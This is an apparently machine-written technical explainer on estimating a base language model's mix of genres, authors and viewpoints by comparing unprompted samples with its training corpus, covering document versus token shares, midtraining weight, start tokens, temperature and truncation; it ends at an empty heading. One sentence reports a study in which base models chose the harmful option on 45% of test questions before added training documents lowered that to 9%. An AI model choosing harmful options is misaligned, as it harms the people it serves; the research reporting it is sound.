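# Estimating a base model's mix of genres, authors and viewpoints from its samples and its training corpus

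## What the method estimates and why it can work

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, about four characters each in ordinary English. Developers train the model on a large collection of documents, called the training corpus. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next in those documents. A base model is a language model after this training, before anyone trains it further to act as an assistant.

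Sampling generates text by repeatedly picking a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. Normally the user supplies an opening, called the prompt. In unconditional sampling, the user supplies nothing, or only the special marker that starts a document. A neutral prompt is a short opening that names no topic and favours no genre. With either approach, a base model may produce a product page, then half a court ruling, then an argument between two strangers about motorcycle tyres.

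Some percentage of a few thousand such outputs are news reports, and some are forum threads. These percentages make up the mix of genres, where genre means the kind of text and not its topic (a news report and a forum thread can both be about interest rates). The outputs also have a mix of authors and a mix of viewpoints, meaning the positions that texts take on contested questions. The method estimates these proportions in both the outputs and the training corpus, and compares the two.

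### Two mixtures with different weights

Suppose every document belongs to one of K genres. The probability of drawing a particular document x from the corpus is then

p(x) = Σ aᵢ pᵢ(x)

where aᵢ is genre i's share of the corpus and pᵢ(x) is the probability of x among documents of that genre. The shares sum to one. One can read the formula as a two-step lottery: pick a genre with probabilities aᵢ, then pick a document from within it. Developers build corpora in much this way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) writes current training data as a weighted sum of natural language, code and mathematics, and reports that code and mathematics together make up 15% of the first-stage data of one recent open model, SmolLM3.

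Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, describe the model's output with the same sum and different weights:

q(x) = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(x)

The πᵢ are the effective mix, the proportions in which the model generates each category. Luo and colleagues say π may differ from a because of training dynamics, underfitting, or the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw.

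The second formula makes the strong assumption that the model's news reports look like the corpus's and differ only in frequency. Statisticians call this label shift, and the correction for classifier error depends on it. The assumption holds better at the start of a sample than at the end. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models of up to 70 billion parameters the beginning of a human text and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The randomness of the output rose steadily with length, while that of human text stayed level. On prose, the larger models drifted about as fast as the smaller ones. A long sample may therefore begin as a clean encyclopedia entry and end as text that fits no genre in the corpus.

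The categories can also be speakers. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) treat a base model as a mixture of speakers, each with their own beliefs, moods and goals. The text so far makes some speakers more probable than others, and the next remark comes from a speaker who is still plausible. The method samples from an empty prompt because no text has narrowed the mixture yet.

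In the formula above, x is a whole document, so aᵢ is a document share, meaning a category's fraction of all documents. This can be very different from its token share, which is its fraction of all tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports that books supplied 30% of the training text for its model Chinchilla, counting repetitions. But the corpus held only 4 million books, against 604 million pages in its main web collection. After adjusting for how often training went through each source, books make up about one in 400 documents (own calculation). A model that matched this corpus perfectly would start a book about that often, and each book would be very long.

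The representation ratio πᵢ / aᵢ is a category's share in the samples divided by its share in the corpus, with both shares measured in the same way. A ratio of 1 means the model reproduces the corpus share, and a ratio of 2 means it produces twice that share. Luo and colleagues compared the published recipe of OLMo 3, an open model, with the mix they estimated from its output. Code from GitHub made up 7.06% of the recipe and 12.38% of the estimate, a ratio of 1.75, while books made up 12.60% and 3.44%, a ratio of 0.27 (ratios are own calculations). The model may over-produce code and under-produce books, but some of the gap for books could come from the units, because a recipe that counts tokens gives books far more weight than a count of sampled texts does. Errors in the count also distort the ratio more when a category is tiny. Wikipedia, at 0.04% of the recipe and 8.31% of the estimate,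 has a ratio of about 208, which looks much more like the result of encyclopedic prose from other sources being mislabeled as Wikipedia than of the model over-producing Wikipedia text.

### Why training pushes the two mixes together

Training minimises log loss. When the next token arrives, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. Summed over a document, this comes to −log q(x). Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the standard decomposition of its average, which for whole documents reads

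average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over documents from the corpus. It is zero when the model's distribution equals the data distribution, and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when q = p, and if the genres are distinct, q = p implies π = a.

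Suppose the genres don't overlap and the model is perfect within each one. The loss on a document x of genre i is then −log πᵢ − log pᵢ(x), where πᵢ is the model's share of genre i and pᵢ is the distribution of documents within that genre. Only the first term depends on the mix. Its average over the corpus is −Σ aᵢ log πᵢ, where aᵢ is the corpus share of genre i. This average is smallest when πᵢ = aᵢ, and its excess over that minimum is Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/πᵢ).

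If a model set its genre shares through one adjustable score per genre, converted to probabilities with a softmax, the slope of the average loss with respect to score i would be πᵢ − aᵢ, the model's share of genre i minus that genre's share in the training corpus (own calculation). If the model's share were ten percentage points too high, the slope would be 0.1, and training would push the score down until the two shares matched. A real network has no separate score for each genre. Its choice of genre is spread over the first few tokens, and the same internal numbers are also used for thousands of other purposes.

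No real model reaches the minimum, so an argument about the minimum is of limited use for real models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a version with weaker assumptions. They prove that, for any function that sorts outputs into classes, a model's confidence in its top class matches how often that class is right exactly when no reweighting of that class, based on the confidence alone, would lower the loss. For example, if a model puts 70% on its top answer and is right 60% of the time in such cases, shifting weight away from that answer would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that base training leaves few simple improvements of this kind to be made, provided the model can easily predict its own class probabilities before it starts to generate.

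The tests used four sets of questions, with 50 sampled answers per question, and models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many models with assistant training were overconfident. The theory should also apply to documents generated without a prompt, because a genre classifier also sorts outputs into classes, but this is an extrapolation from question answering.

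Mansour and Heckel tested the unprompted case in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024). They generated text from two small base models, starting from a single random token 2,048 times each, and classified the outputs by source. Each source's share of the outputs came close to its known share of the training data, except where two of the sources were overlapping web crawls.

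### Why a low loss does not guarantee the right mix

Take a corpus with two genres at 80% and 20%, and a model that is flawless within each genre but opens its documents at 70% and 30%. The excess loss is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.1068 − 0.0811 ≈ 0.026 nats

per document (own calculation). If the genres overlap, so that some documents could belong to either, the penalty is smaller still.

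The total loss on a document is far larger than the loss the wrong mix adds. The Chinchilla scaling fit, as reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives an irreducible loss of about 1.69 nats per token, or 1,690 nats for a document of 1,000 tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 0.446 nats per byte on recent web text for a base model of 9.7 billion parameters, which is about 1,785 nats for the same document at four bytes per token. The wrong mix adds one part in 70,000 to this total (own calculation), so the third most common genre in a corpus could double its share of the output without a noticeable change in the loss curve.

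Much worse errors also raise the loss only slightly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that draws from a good distribution 1% of the time and from noise the other 99%. This mixture gives any real document at least one hundredth of the probability that the good distribution gives it, so the loss on the document rises by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. The paper discusses images, but the argument applies to any high-dimensional data. For the 1,000-token document, 4.61 nats is about 0.25% of the loss.

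Conversely, a measured loss can in principle put a ceiling on the error in the mix. Pinsker's inequality caps the error in any category's share at the square root of half the KL divergence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume a loss floor of 0.334 nats per byte for their web text, which leaves the 9.7-billion-parameter model with roughly 450 reducible nats per document and a ceiling of 15 (own calculation). Shares cannot differ by more than 1, so this ceiling rules out no possible error. Their scoring also skips the first 64 tokens of each passage, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out the tokens where a document's genre gets settled.

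Hoffmann and colleagues report a small piece of evidence from real models. Chinchilla had a lower loss than its predecessor Gopher on every part of a large test collection, but the average toxicity score of 25,000 unprompted samples was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. The two models had nearly the same training mixture, so the similar scores may mean that both reproduced that mixture about equally well. Either way, the lower loss did not indicate what the samples would contain.

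Counting genres in an afternoon's worth of samples can clearly reveal an error that barely affects the loss. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for a genre with a true share of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so 80% is nearly seven standard errors away (own calculation, assuming correct labels).

### What the corpus contains, what comes out unprompted, and what the model can do

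It is easy to confuse the mix of text in the corpus, the mix the model generates unprompted, and the range of text it can produce when asked. One can measure the first by counting, without running any model. The second is the effective mix, π. The model's ability to produce a kind of text when asked is very little evidence of how common that text is in the corpus or in the model's unprompted output.

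A model that writes an excellent sonnet on request may almost never produce one by default, so testing its sonnets cannot reveal how many the corpus held. Suppose sonnets make up 1% of a model's unprompted output, and a user supplies an opening line that is 10,000 times more probable in a sonnet than elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the continuation is then a sonnet about 99% of the time. If sonnets made up 10% of the unprompted output, the figure would be 99.9% (own calculation), less than one percentage point higher. Theis and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their model, whose unprompted output is 99% noise, would still classify real images well.

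The method applies to base models because assistant training replaces the default. Kang and colleagues argue that this training makes the speaker largely independent of the context, so the model answers nearly everything in one consistent voice.

An estimate of the effective mix has two main uses. Developers often do not disclose their training proportions, but a base model's output gives outsiders some evidence of them. Where the corpus is public, comparing it with the output helps to explain the model's default voices and views, since a slant may come straight from the corpus or the model may have added to it.

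The procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the categories, the corpus for comparison, and the unit (tokens or documents).
2. Draw many samples with an empty or neutral prompt, a step that began with people informally reading whatever came out.
3. Label the samples and a random set of corpus documents with the same classifier.
4. Correct both sets of counts for the classifier's known errors, using the label-shift estimator.
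5. For authors and set phrases, which are often too rare for a random set of documents, count occurrences with a corpus index, a data structure that finds any phrase in the whole corpus quickly.
6. Compute the representation ratios, then run held-out corpus documents through the same steps as a null comparison, to see how large a gap appears when there is none.

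## Choosing what the samples are compared with

A representation ratio divides a category's share of the samples by its share of the corpus, and the corpus share can vary tenfold depending on how one measures it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an open corpus of 22 sources, including English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's share is 0.8%, 1.5%, 4.1% or 8.1%, depending on whether one counts bytes or documents, and whether each document counts once or as often as training repeats it (own calculation). If 8.1% of a model's samples were encyclopedia articles, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to about 10.

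### Tokens or documents

Developers usually join the training documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes this layout for its own models. The position right after a marker occurs once per document, whether the document is a two-line forum reply or a long novel. The loss at that position is lowest when the model starts each kind of text as often as documents of that kind occur. Samples that start from the marker should therefore be compared with each kind's share of documents.

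Published recipes usually count tokens. To convert, divide each source's token share by its mean document length, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

dᵢ = (tᵢ / ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ (tⱼ / ℓⱼ)

where dᵢ is source i's document share, tᵢ its token share and ℓᵢ its mean document length. (A source with a million tokens and 500 tokens per document has 2,000 documents, and that's all the formula uses.) Bytes work as well as tokens, provided that shares and lengths both use them. Gao and colleagues give both in bytes. Here is the result for seven of the sources, with repetitions counted (document shares are own calculations over all 22 sources):

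| Source | Mean document size (KiB) | Share of bytes | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered web pages) | 4.33 | 18.11% | 24.7% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 3.85 | 10.01% | 15.4% |
| PubMed Central (full biomedical papers) | 30.55 | 14.40% | 2.8% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 15.06 | 6.12% | 2.4% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.16 | 5.13% | 14.0% |
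| PubMed Abstracts | 1.30 | 3.07% | 14.0% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 398.73 | 2.17% | 0.03% |

The Pile's biomedical papers take up almost five times as many bytes as its biomedical abstracts, but the abstracts are five times as numerous. A model that reproduced The Pile perfectly would start a Gutenberg book about once in 3,100 samples, so an analyst who finds none in 1,000 can't tell from that whether the model neglects old books.

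The conversion also changes the comparison that Luo and colleagues made for OLMo 3, because their ratios of 1.75 for code and 0.27 for books use token shares. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists documents as well as tokens. Code makes up 13.8% of the documents, which lowers its ratio to 0.90. The 12.60% token share used for books matches the share of academic PDFs in the recipe, which has no separate source of books. These PDFs are long and make up only 2.2% of documents, so the ratio for books rises to 1.6 and the apparent shortage becomes an excess (own calculations).

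Ettinger and colleagues describe their document counts as counts of unique documents, but the counts for code, arXiv papers and maths pages must include repeats, because they are two to four times as large in the training mix as in the pool it was drawn from. If the count for web pages left repeats out, the ratio for code could be as high as 1.4.

Document share is the right comparison only for samples that begin where documents begin. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile in windows of 2,048 tokens. An average Gutenberg book fills about 58 such windows, only one of which contains the opening (own calculation). If an analyst samples such a model without the marker, the text could start anywhere in a document, so token share is probably the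 better comparison.

Counting tokens in the output doesn't solve the problem, because a sampled book stops at the sampling limit, perhaps after 1,000 of its 120,000 tokens. The output's token shares therefore match neither column of the table. It is simpler to count documents in both the samples and the corpus, and to cut the corpus documents to the length of the samples before labelling them.

### The mixture as trained

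OLMo 3's web text began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues removed spam, adult pages, non-English pages and pages of the wrong length, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of other documents. After they removed these and near-copies, and cut out repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, about one in 26 of the original.

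The later filters also changed the mix of genres. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page with a quality classifier. Its positive examples came from instruction data, chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its negative examples were ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it resembles an explanation or an assistant's answer. Within each topic, they repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. They set the topic proportions by training many small models on different mixes and choosing the mix with the best predicted results on test tasks. This sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software.

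Comparing OLMo 3's samples with a random slice of Common Crawl will make the model seem to over-produce explanatory writing about science. Much of that excess could come from the developers' choice of training data. To learn what the model added, we have to compare its samples with the data mixture used in training.

A document counts once for each time training passes over it, because each pass adds another term to the loss. The raw sizes in the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) leave out these repeats. GitHub is 11.5% of the raw bytes (own calculation) but 7.6% of the weighted mixture, because training passes over most other sources more than once. Models don't respond to repetition in exact proportion. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, yet models generate duplicated passages less often than perfect memorisation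 would predict. Repeated sources therefore call for some caution, but the repeats still belong in the count.

Pythia also has a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. Removing duplicates can remove the extra passes too, so the published weights may not hold for that version.

Data recipes list sources, which correspond only loosely to genres. A web crawl, for example, contains news, cooking recipes, forum threads and a good deal of copied Wikipedia text. To measure genres, the analyst needs random documents from the mixture. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew up to 500,000 documents per corpus by reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. The program keeps the first N documents, then keeps each later document with probability N/k, where k is the document's position in the sequence.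 Each time it keeps a new document, it discards a randomly chosen one of the N it already holds. Every document has the same chance of ending up in the sample, so the sample can be used to estimate each genre's share of documents. Ceron and colleagues left out the code and mathematics subsets, which is sensible for studying politics but would bias a count of genres.

### Which stage of training

Developers now train many base models on two or more data mixtures in turn. After the bulk of training, they add a shorter stage, called midtraining, on more selective data. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as widespread in state-of-the-art systems. The result still counts as a base model because it is still trained to predict the next token.

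OLMo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of a corpus called Dolma 3 Mix, then on 100 billion tokens of another called Dolmino, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the size of the model. Grouping the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list by kind gives the following shares (own calculations):

| Kind of source | Dolma 3 Mix, tokens | Dolma 3 Mix, documents | Dolmino, tokens | Dolmino, documents |
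|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 78.6% | 83.9% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| Code | 6.9% | 13.6% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Academic papers and PDFs | 14.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.1% | none | none |
| Machine-written mathematics | none | none | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| Machine-written questions and answers | none | none | 13.9% | 54.2% |
| Instructions and reasoning traces | none | none | 14.4% | 8.3% |

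One source accounts for most of the questions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues used a chatbot to turn Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions, and the mix contains 101 million of these, averaging 58 tokens. They are 5.9% of Dolmino's tokens but 43% of its documents. Over the two training stages together, they make up about 2.5% of document openings. A model would therefore start about 2.5% of its samples with such a question if its samples reflected all training documents equally, and 43% if they reflected only the last mixture.

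OLMo 3's developers offer a way around this because they released checkpoints, the saved states of the model, from each stage. One can sample the model from the end of the first stage and compare it with Dolma 3 Mix alone, then sample the finished base model to see what changed. The last mixture may vary even within one model family. For OLMo 2, developers drew midtraining mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from the same pool. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists their contents. The mathematics set appears once, twice and four times in the three mixes, making up 20.8%, 17.5% and 10.8% of them, respectively.

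### How much the last stage weighs

Midtraining supplied 1.6% of OLMo 3's tokens. It probably had more than 1.6% of the influence on the model's output, but it is unlikely to have replaced the influence of the pretraining mixture.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, start from a property of AdamW, the usual training algorithm: the finished model's internal numbers are a weighted average of all the updates made along the way. The weight of update i is

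cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − ηₙλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate, the size of the step at update i, λ is the weight decay, a small shrinkage applied at every step, and n is the last update. Every later step shrinks the contribution of an early update. A late update escapes most of the shrinking, but developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end, and then ηᵢ is tiny.

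Suppose the average spans about a tenth of the run, which is within the range Bergsma and colleagues tested. With a constant learning rate, the last 1.6% of updates would carry 15% of the weight. If the rate fell steadily to zero over those updates, they would carry about 8%, still nearly five times their share of the tokens (own calculation). These percentages describe influence on the model's parameters, and the mix of genres in its output may not shift in proportion.

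To test the idea, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models ten times, each time placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The best position was late in the run, but not always in the last tenth. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth after 70% of training, code placed before the drop helped more than code placed after it. They use the same reasoning to explain why Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on mathematics problems at the end, although this helped the small model. That final training lasted about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero.

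Two other groups found a similar dependence on the learning-rate schedule. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated data over the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell quickly, but hurt slightly when the rate fell gradually throughout. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when the learning rate fell gradually, saving the target data for the end was worse than spreading it evenly.

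Some evidence concerns the text that models produce. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that long reasoning traces in a late mixture skewed the model towards reasoning-style output, so the developers reduced them. Ettinger and colleagues included chat transcripts with special formatting markers in short late-stage runs. The base models then kept printing the markers, and the score on a mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. This case is extreme because the markers had never occurred in earlier training and nothing counteracted them.

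Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at different points in the training data of models with a billion parameters. The models memorised more when the insertions all fell in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. By the end, the models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter. A model is much less likely to forget a genre than a single passage, because it continues to train on other examples of the genre.

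In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how a base model's behaviour changed when they added machine-written documents about AI systems acting well to its training data. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. The share of test questions on which the model chose the harmful option fell from 45% to 9%. Adding such documents only in midtraining, the last 10% of training, achieved most of the benefit.

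The main evidence against assuming that late text always dominates comes from Nishida and colleagues, who measured how far each training example moved a model towards its final state. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average example had its largest effect at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, 8 to 10% of examples moved the model away from its final state. But Pythia trains on the same mixture throughout, so its late documents contain little that is new. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models whose mixture changes late in training.

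None of these experiments measured the genres of unprompted output before and after the last stage, so the weight of that stage, w, has to be estimated from the samples. The expected mix can be modelled as (1 − w) × Dolma 3 Mix + w × Dolmino, in document shares, and w estimated from a category that is common in one and rare in the other. The Reddit questions would work if labelled documents confirm that Dolma 3 Mix has few like them. If 10% of samples were short multiple-choice questions, w would be about 0.23, compared with 0.06 if every document counted equally (own calculation). If the same w doesn't also predict the shares of code and mathematics, no single weighting of the two stages describes the model.

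### When the developers do not disclose the corpus

For most models, the analyst can't sample the training corpus and has to use an open one instead. Luo and colleagues took 5,000 documents from each of six domains in SlimPajama, an open corpus, as examples of each kind of text, and took the true shares from the models' published recipes. This only requires that, for example, code in SlimPajama resembles code in the model's training data. Taking the shares from the open corpus as well requires that the model's developers mixed their data in the same proportions, which is much harder to believe.

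The Pile is a reasonable comparison corpus for English models from around 2021, and Dolma 3 Mix with Dolmino is a reasonable one for recent models. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, suits questions about web text alone. Ettinger and colleagues also name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as models with open data. But Ceron and colleagues counted seven datasets that OLMo 3 shares with the 8-billion-parameter Marin model, and seven that it shares with SmolLM3, so agreement among these models' corpora is partly due to shared data.

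With a stand-in, the measured ratio is the true ratio multiplied by an unknown number:

π / b = (π / a) × (a / b)

Here π is the category's share of the samples, a is its share of the real corpus, and b is its share of the stand-in. A result of 2 could mean that the model produces the category at twice its share of the real corpus, or that the developers used a corpus where the category's share is twice that in the stand-in. More samples and a better classifier won't show which explanation is right.

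How much the choice of corpus matters depends on the category. Wikipedia makes up 8.1% of documents in The Pile and 0.11% in Dolma 3 Mix. If 1% of a model's samples were Wikipedia articles, the model would under-produce them about eightfold relative to The Pile and over-produce them about ninefold relative to Dolma 3 Mix (own calculation). The share of politically engaged documents varies less, from 4.5% to 6.2% across the three non-overlapping pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. The ratio is therefore worth computing against several unrelated corpora and reporting as a range.

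In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave short, topic-neutral openings to 16 models that had been through assistant training but ran without their chat formatting. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Without a corpus to check, Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen trained extensively on such material, which they rightly present as a hypothesis. Even a small part of a corpus can be prominent at one stage of training. Reddit questions are only 0.1% of OLMo 3's training tokens, but they come late and make up 43% of document openings in their stage. Qwen's exam questions could come from a similarly small part of its training data or from its assistant training, and we can't tell which without an open corpus for Qwen.

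## Drawing samples with little or no prompt

An analyst sampling from a base model has to decide how to start each text and how to pick each later token. Either decision can change the measured mix by more than the differences the method is meant to detect.

### Four ways to start

The most direct way to sample a base model is to give it only the marker that separates documents in the training data, so that no prompt wording favours one genre over another. If training included the marker, researchers can compare the mix of samples directly with each category's share of the training documents.

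*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a special start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. Qwen's documentation confirms that Qwen has no start token, but Qwen's developers put an end-of-text token after each document. In training, that token came right before the next document, so it can serve as a start marker.

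A start token is less useful if it opens every training window instead of every document. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes such a layout, with an end token between documents. Most windows begin mid-document, so the model learns to follow the start token with text from the middle of a document. To get document openings from a model trained this way, the analyst should supply the start token and then the end token.

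A second way is to start with one random token, as Mansour and Heckel did when they estimated the training mixtures of two small models. Every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to be drawn, however often documents open with it. If tokens found only in code make up 10% of the vocabulary but open 2% of documents, random starts will use them five times too often. Many tokens also occur mostly in the middle of documents, so the model may continue as if it were already partway through one. In that case, it is better to compare the samples with each category's share of the corpus's tokens than with its share of documents. Mansour and Heckel's estimates were still close to the known shares. Their categories were broad, such as books and web pages, and a single word is usually weak evidence of which category it came from.

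In a different experiment, Mansour and Heckel drew the starting token from the first tokens of the model's own training documents. They generated 8,192 texts from each of three base models, each trained on a different web corpus, and used a classifier to match each text to a corpus. The classifier was right for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of real documents. Starting texts this way works well for studying style, but it hides part of what a representation ratio should measure. Suppose 3% of the corpus documents open with the word "Question", but 6% of the model's texts would if the first token were sampled from the model. Drawing first tokens from the corpus would make the model's figure 3% as well. The method also requires the model's own training corpus, since first tokens from a substitute would reflect the substitute's mix.

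The last option is a neutral prompt, such as "Well," or "This article presents", but no phrase is equally common in all genres. Academic papers and PDFs are 2.4% of the documents in OLMo 3's main training mixture. If a phrase is 20 times as likely to open one of these documents as any other document, a model that matched the mixture perfectly would continue it as one of them 33% of the time (own calculation). Averaging over many prompts reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the result is still the mix that follows those prompts, and most documents begin with none of them.

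### When the model never learned the marker

A special token can be in a model's vocabulary without having appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found untrained special tokens in many models. Developers often include them so that they can fine-tune the model later without changing the vocabulary. The embedding of such a token comes from random initialisation, so the text that follows it is poor evidence about the corpus. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found that some odd tokens made GPT-3's output vary from run to run at temperature 0, where it should be identical each time.

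This may be a problem for Pythia. In *Sequence "packing" logic*, a user named pietrolesci reported that a small sample of Pythia's tokenised training data had no end-of-text tokens between documents. Another user searched a released copy of the deduplicated data and also found none. If the released files match what the models trained on, starting a Pythia sample from the end-of-text token is a mistake, and starting from a random token is safer.

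Leaving out a marker the model depends on can do even more damage. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports experiments with models of about 120 million parameters. One model always had a start token in first position during training. Its loss was 2.69 nats per token with the start token and 7.56 without it, which is like going from a choice among 15 equally likely tokens to one among 1,900 (own calculation). Another model was trained with only end tokens between documents, and its loss was almost the same with a marker in front (2.69) as without one (2.70).

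The effect is smaller in large released models and does not always go in the same direction. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that every Gemma model it tested predicted text worse without the start token. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues measured a loss of 2.66 with the token and 2.79 without it. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better without it, with a loss of 2.39 compared with 2.44. But these losses exclude the first position, where the choice of opening happens. A model could therefore score well without the start token and still produce the wrong mix of openings.

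A more direct test, which is easy to run, is to measure the model's loss on the first 20 tokens of a few hundred documents of known origin, once after the marker and once after an ordinary token picked at random. If training included the marker at document boundaries, the model should predict the openings clearly better after the marker. If the two losses are about equal, the model does not use the marker as a sign that a document is beginning.

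Two smaller problems are also worth checking for. Peng and colleagues propose a training method that removes the loss term at the start token. A model trained that way doesn't learn to predict what follows the start token, so its first token would be arbitrary even though the start token was in all its training data. The second problem is duplication, since some software adds the start token automatically and the analyst may also type it. In Peng and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1, a second copy raised the loss only from 2.66 to 2.68, while eight copies raised it to 2.93. One duplicate barely changes the average loss, but two start tokens in a row may never have occurred in training, so it is worth printing the actual input once before generating thousands of texts.

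### Temperature

Temperature changes the model's probabilities before each draw. If pᵢ is the probability of token i and T is the temperature, the new probability is

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely one.

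Suppose the first token decides between two genres, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, or odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 changes the odds to 4^(1/0.7), or about 7.2 to 1, which makes the split 88/12. Rare genres shrink by a much larger factor, and one that should appear in 1% of samples appears in 0.14%.

Real genres rarely have one opening token each, and this makes the distortion harder to predict. Take two genres that are equally common. Every text in the first begins with the same token, while texts in the second begin with any of 50 tokens, each equally likely. Lowering the temperature strengthens the single common token at the expense of the 50 rarer ones (own calculations throughout the table):

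| Temperature | 80/20 split, one opening token each | 99/1 split, one opening token each | 50/50 split, one opening token against fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94/6 | 99.99/0.01 | 98/2 |
| 0.7 | 88/12 | 99.86/0.14 | 84/16 |
| 1.0 | 80/20 | 99/1 | 50/50 |
| 1.3 | 74/26 | 97/3 | 29/71 |

Low temperatures therefore favour genres with stereotyped openings, such as exam questions or source files that begin with a licence notice, while high temperatures favour genres with varied openings. An analyst can't correct for this with a simple formula, because the size of the error depends on how each genre's probability is spread over its possible openings, and further error is introduced at each later token.

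### Truncation

Many people also limit the choice of tokens with a method called top-p. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9, an 80/20 split between two tokens stays the same, because it takes both tokens to reach 90%. A 92/8 split becomes 100/0, so if the two tokens begin different genres, the less likely genre disappears from the samples.

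The cut applies at every step, so if each step removes close to 10% of the probability, ten steps rule out openings that carried up to 65% of the model's total probability (own calculation). The effect on the mix may be much smaller, because most of those openings probably belong to genres that also have more ordinary ones. But if all of a genre's openings are unusual, drawing more samples will not recover it.

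The right setting for measuring the mix is temperature 1 with no truncation. The samples then come from the distribution that training fitted to the corpus. The reasons to expect the model's genre shares to match those of the corpus apply only to that distribution.

Some of the sampled text will be broken. If the model puts 0.1% of its probability on senseless tokens at each step, its loss rises by only 0.001 nats per token, out of a total of about 1.7, so training does little to remove the last of them. Yet at that rate, a 1,000-token sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one senseless token, and a 200-token sample has an 18% chance (own calculations). The model then continues from the mistake, and sometimes the text never becomes coherent again.

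Lowering the temperature or truncating makes sense for producing one good text, but for counting genres, a few garbled samples, counted as garbled, are better than fluent samples in the wrong proportions. If the text is too broken to label, a reasonable compromise is to draw the first 50 or so tokens at temperature 1 without truncation, then apply a mild top-p of 0.95. This doesn't affect the openings, but it makes the later text blander than real documents. That could mislead a classifier, so some fully untruncated samples should go through the same classifier as a check.

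### Why the most likely output does not reveal the mix

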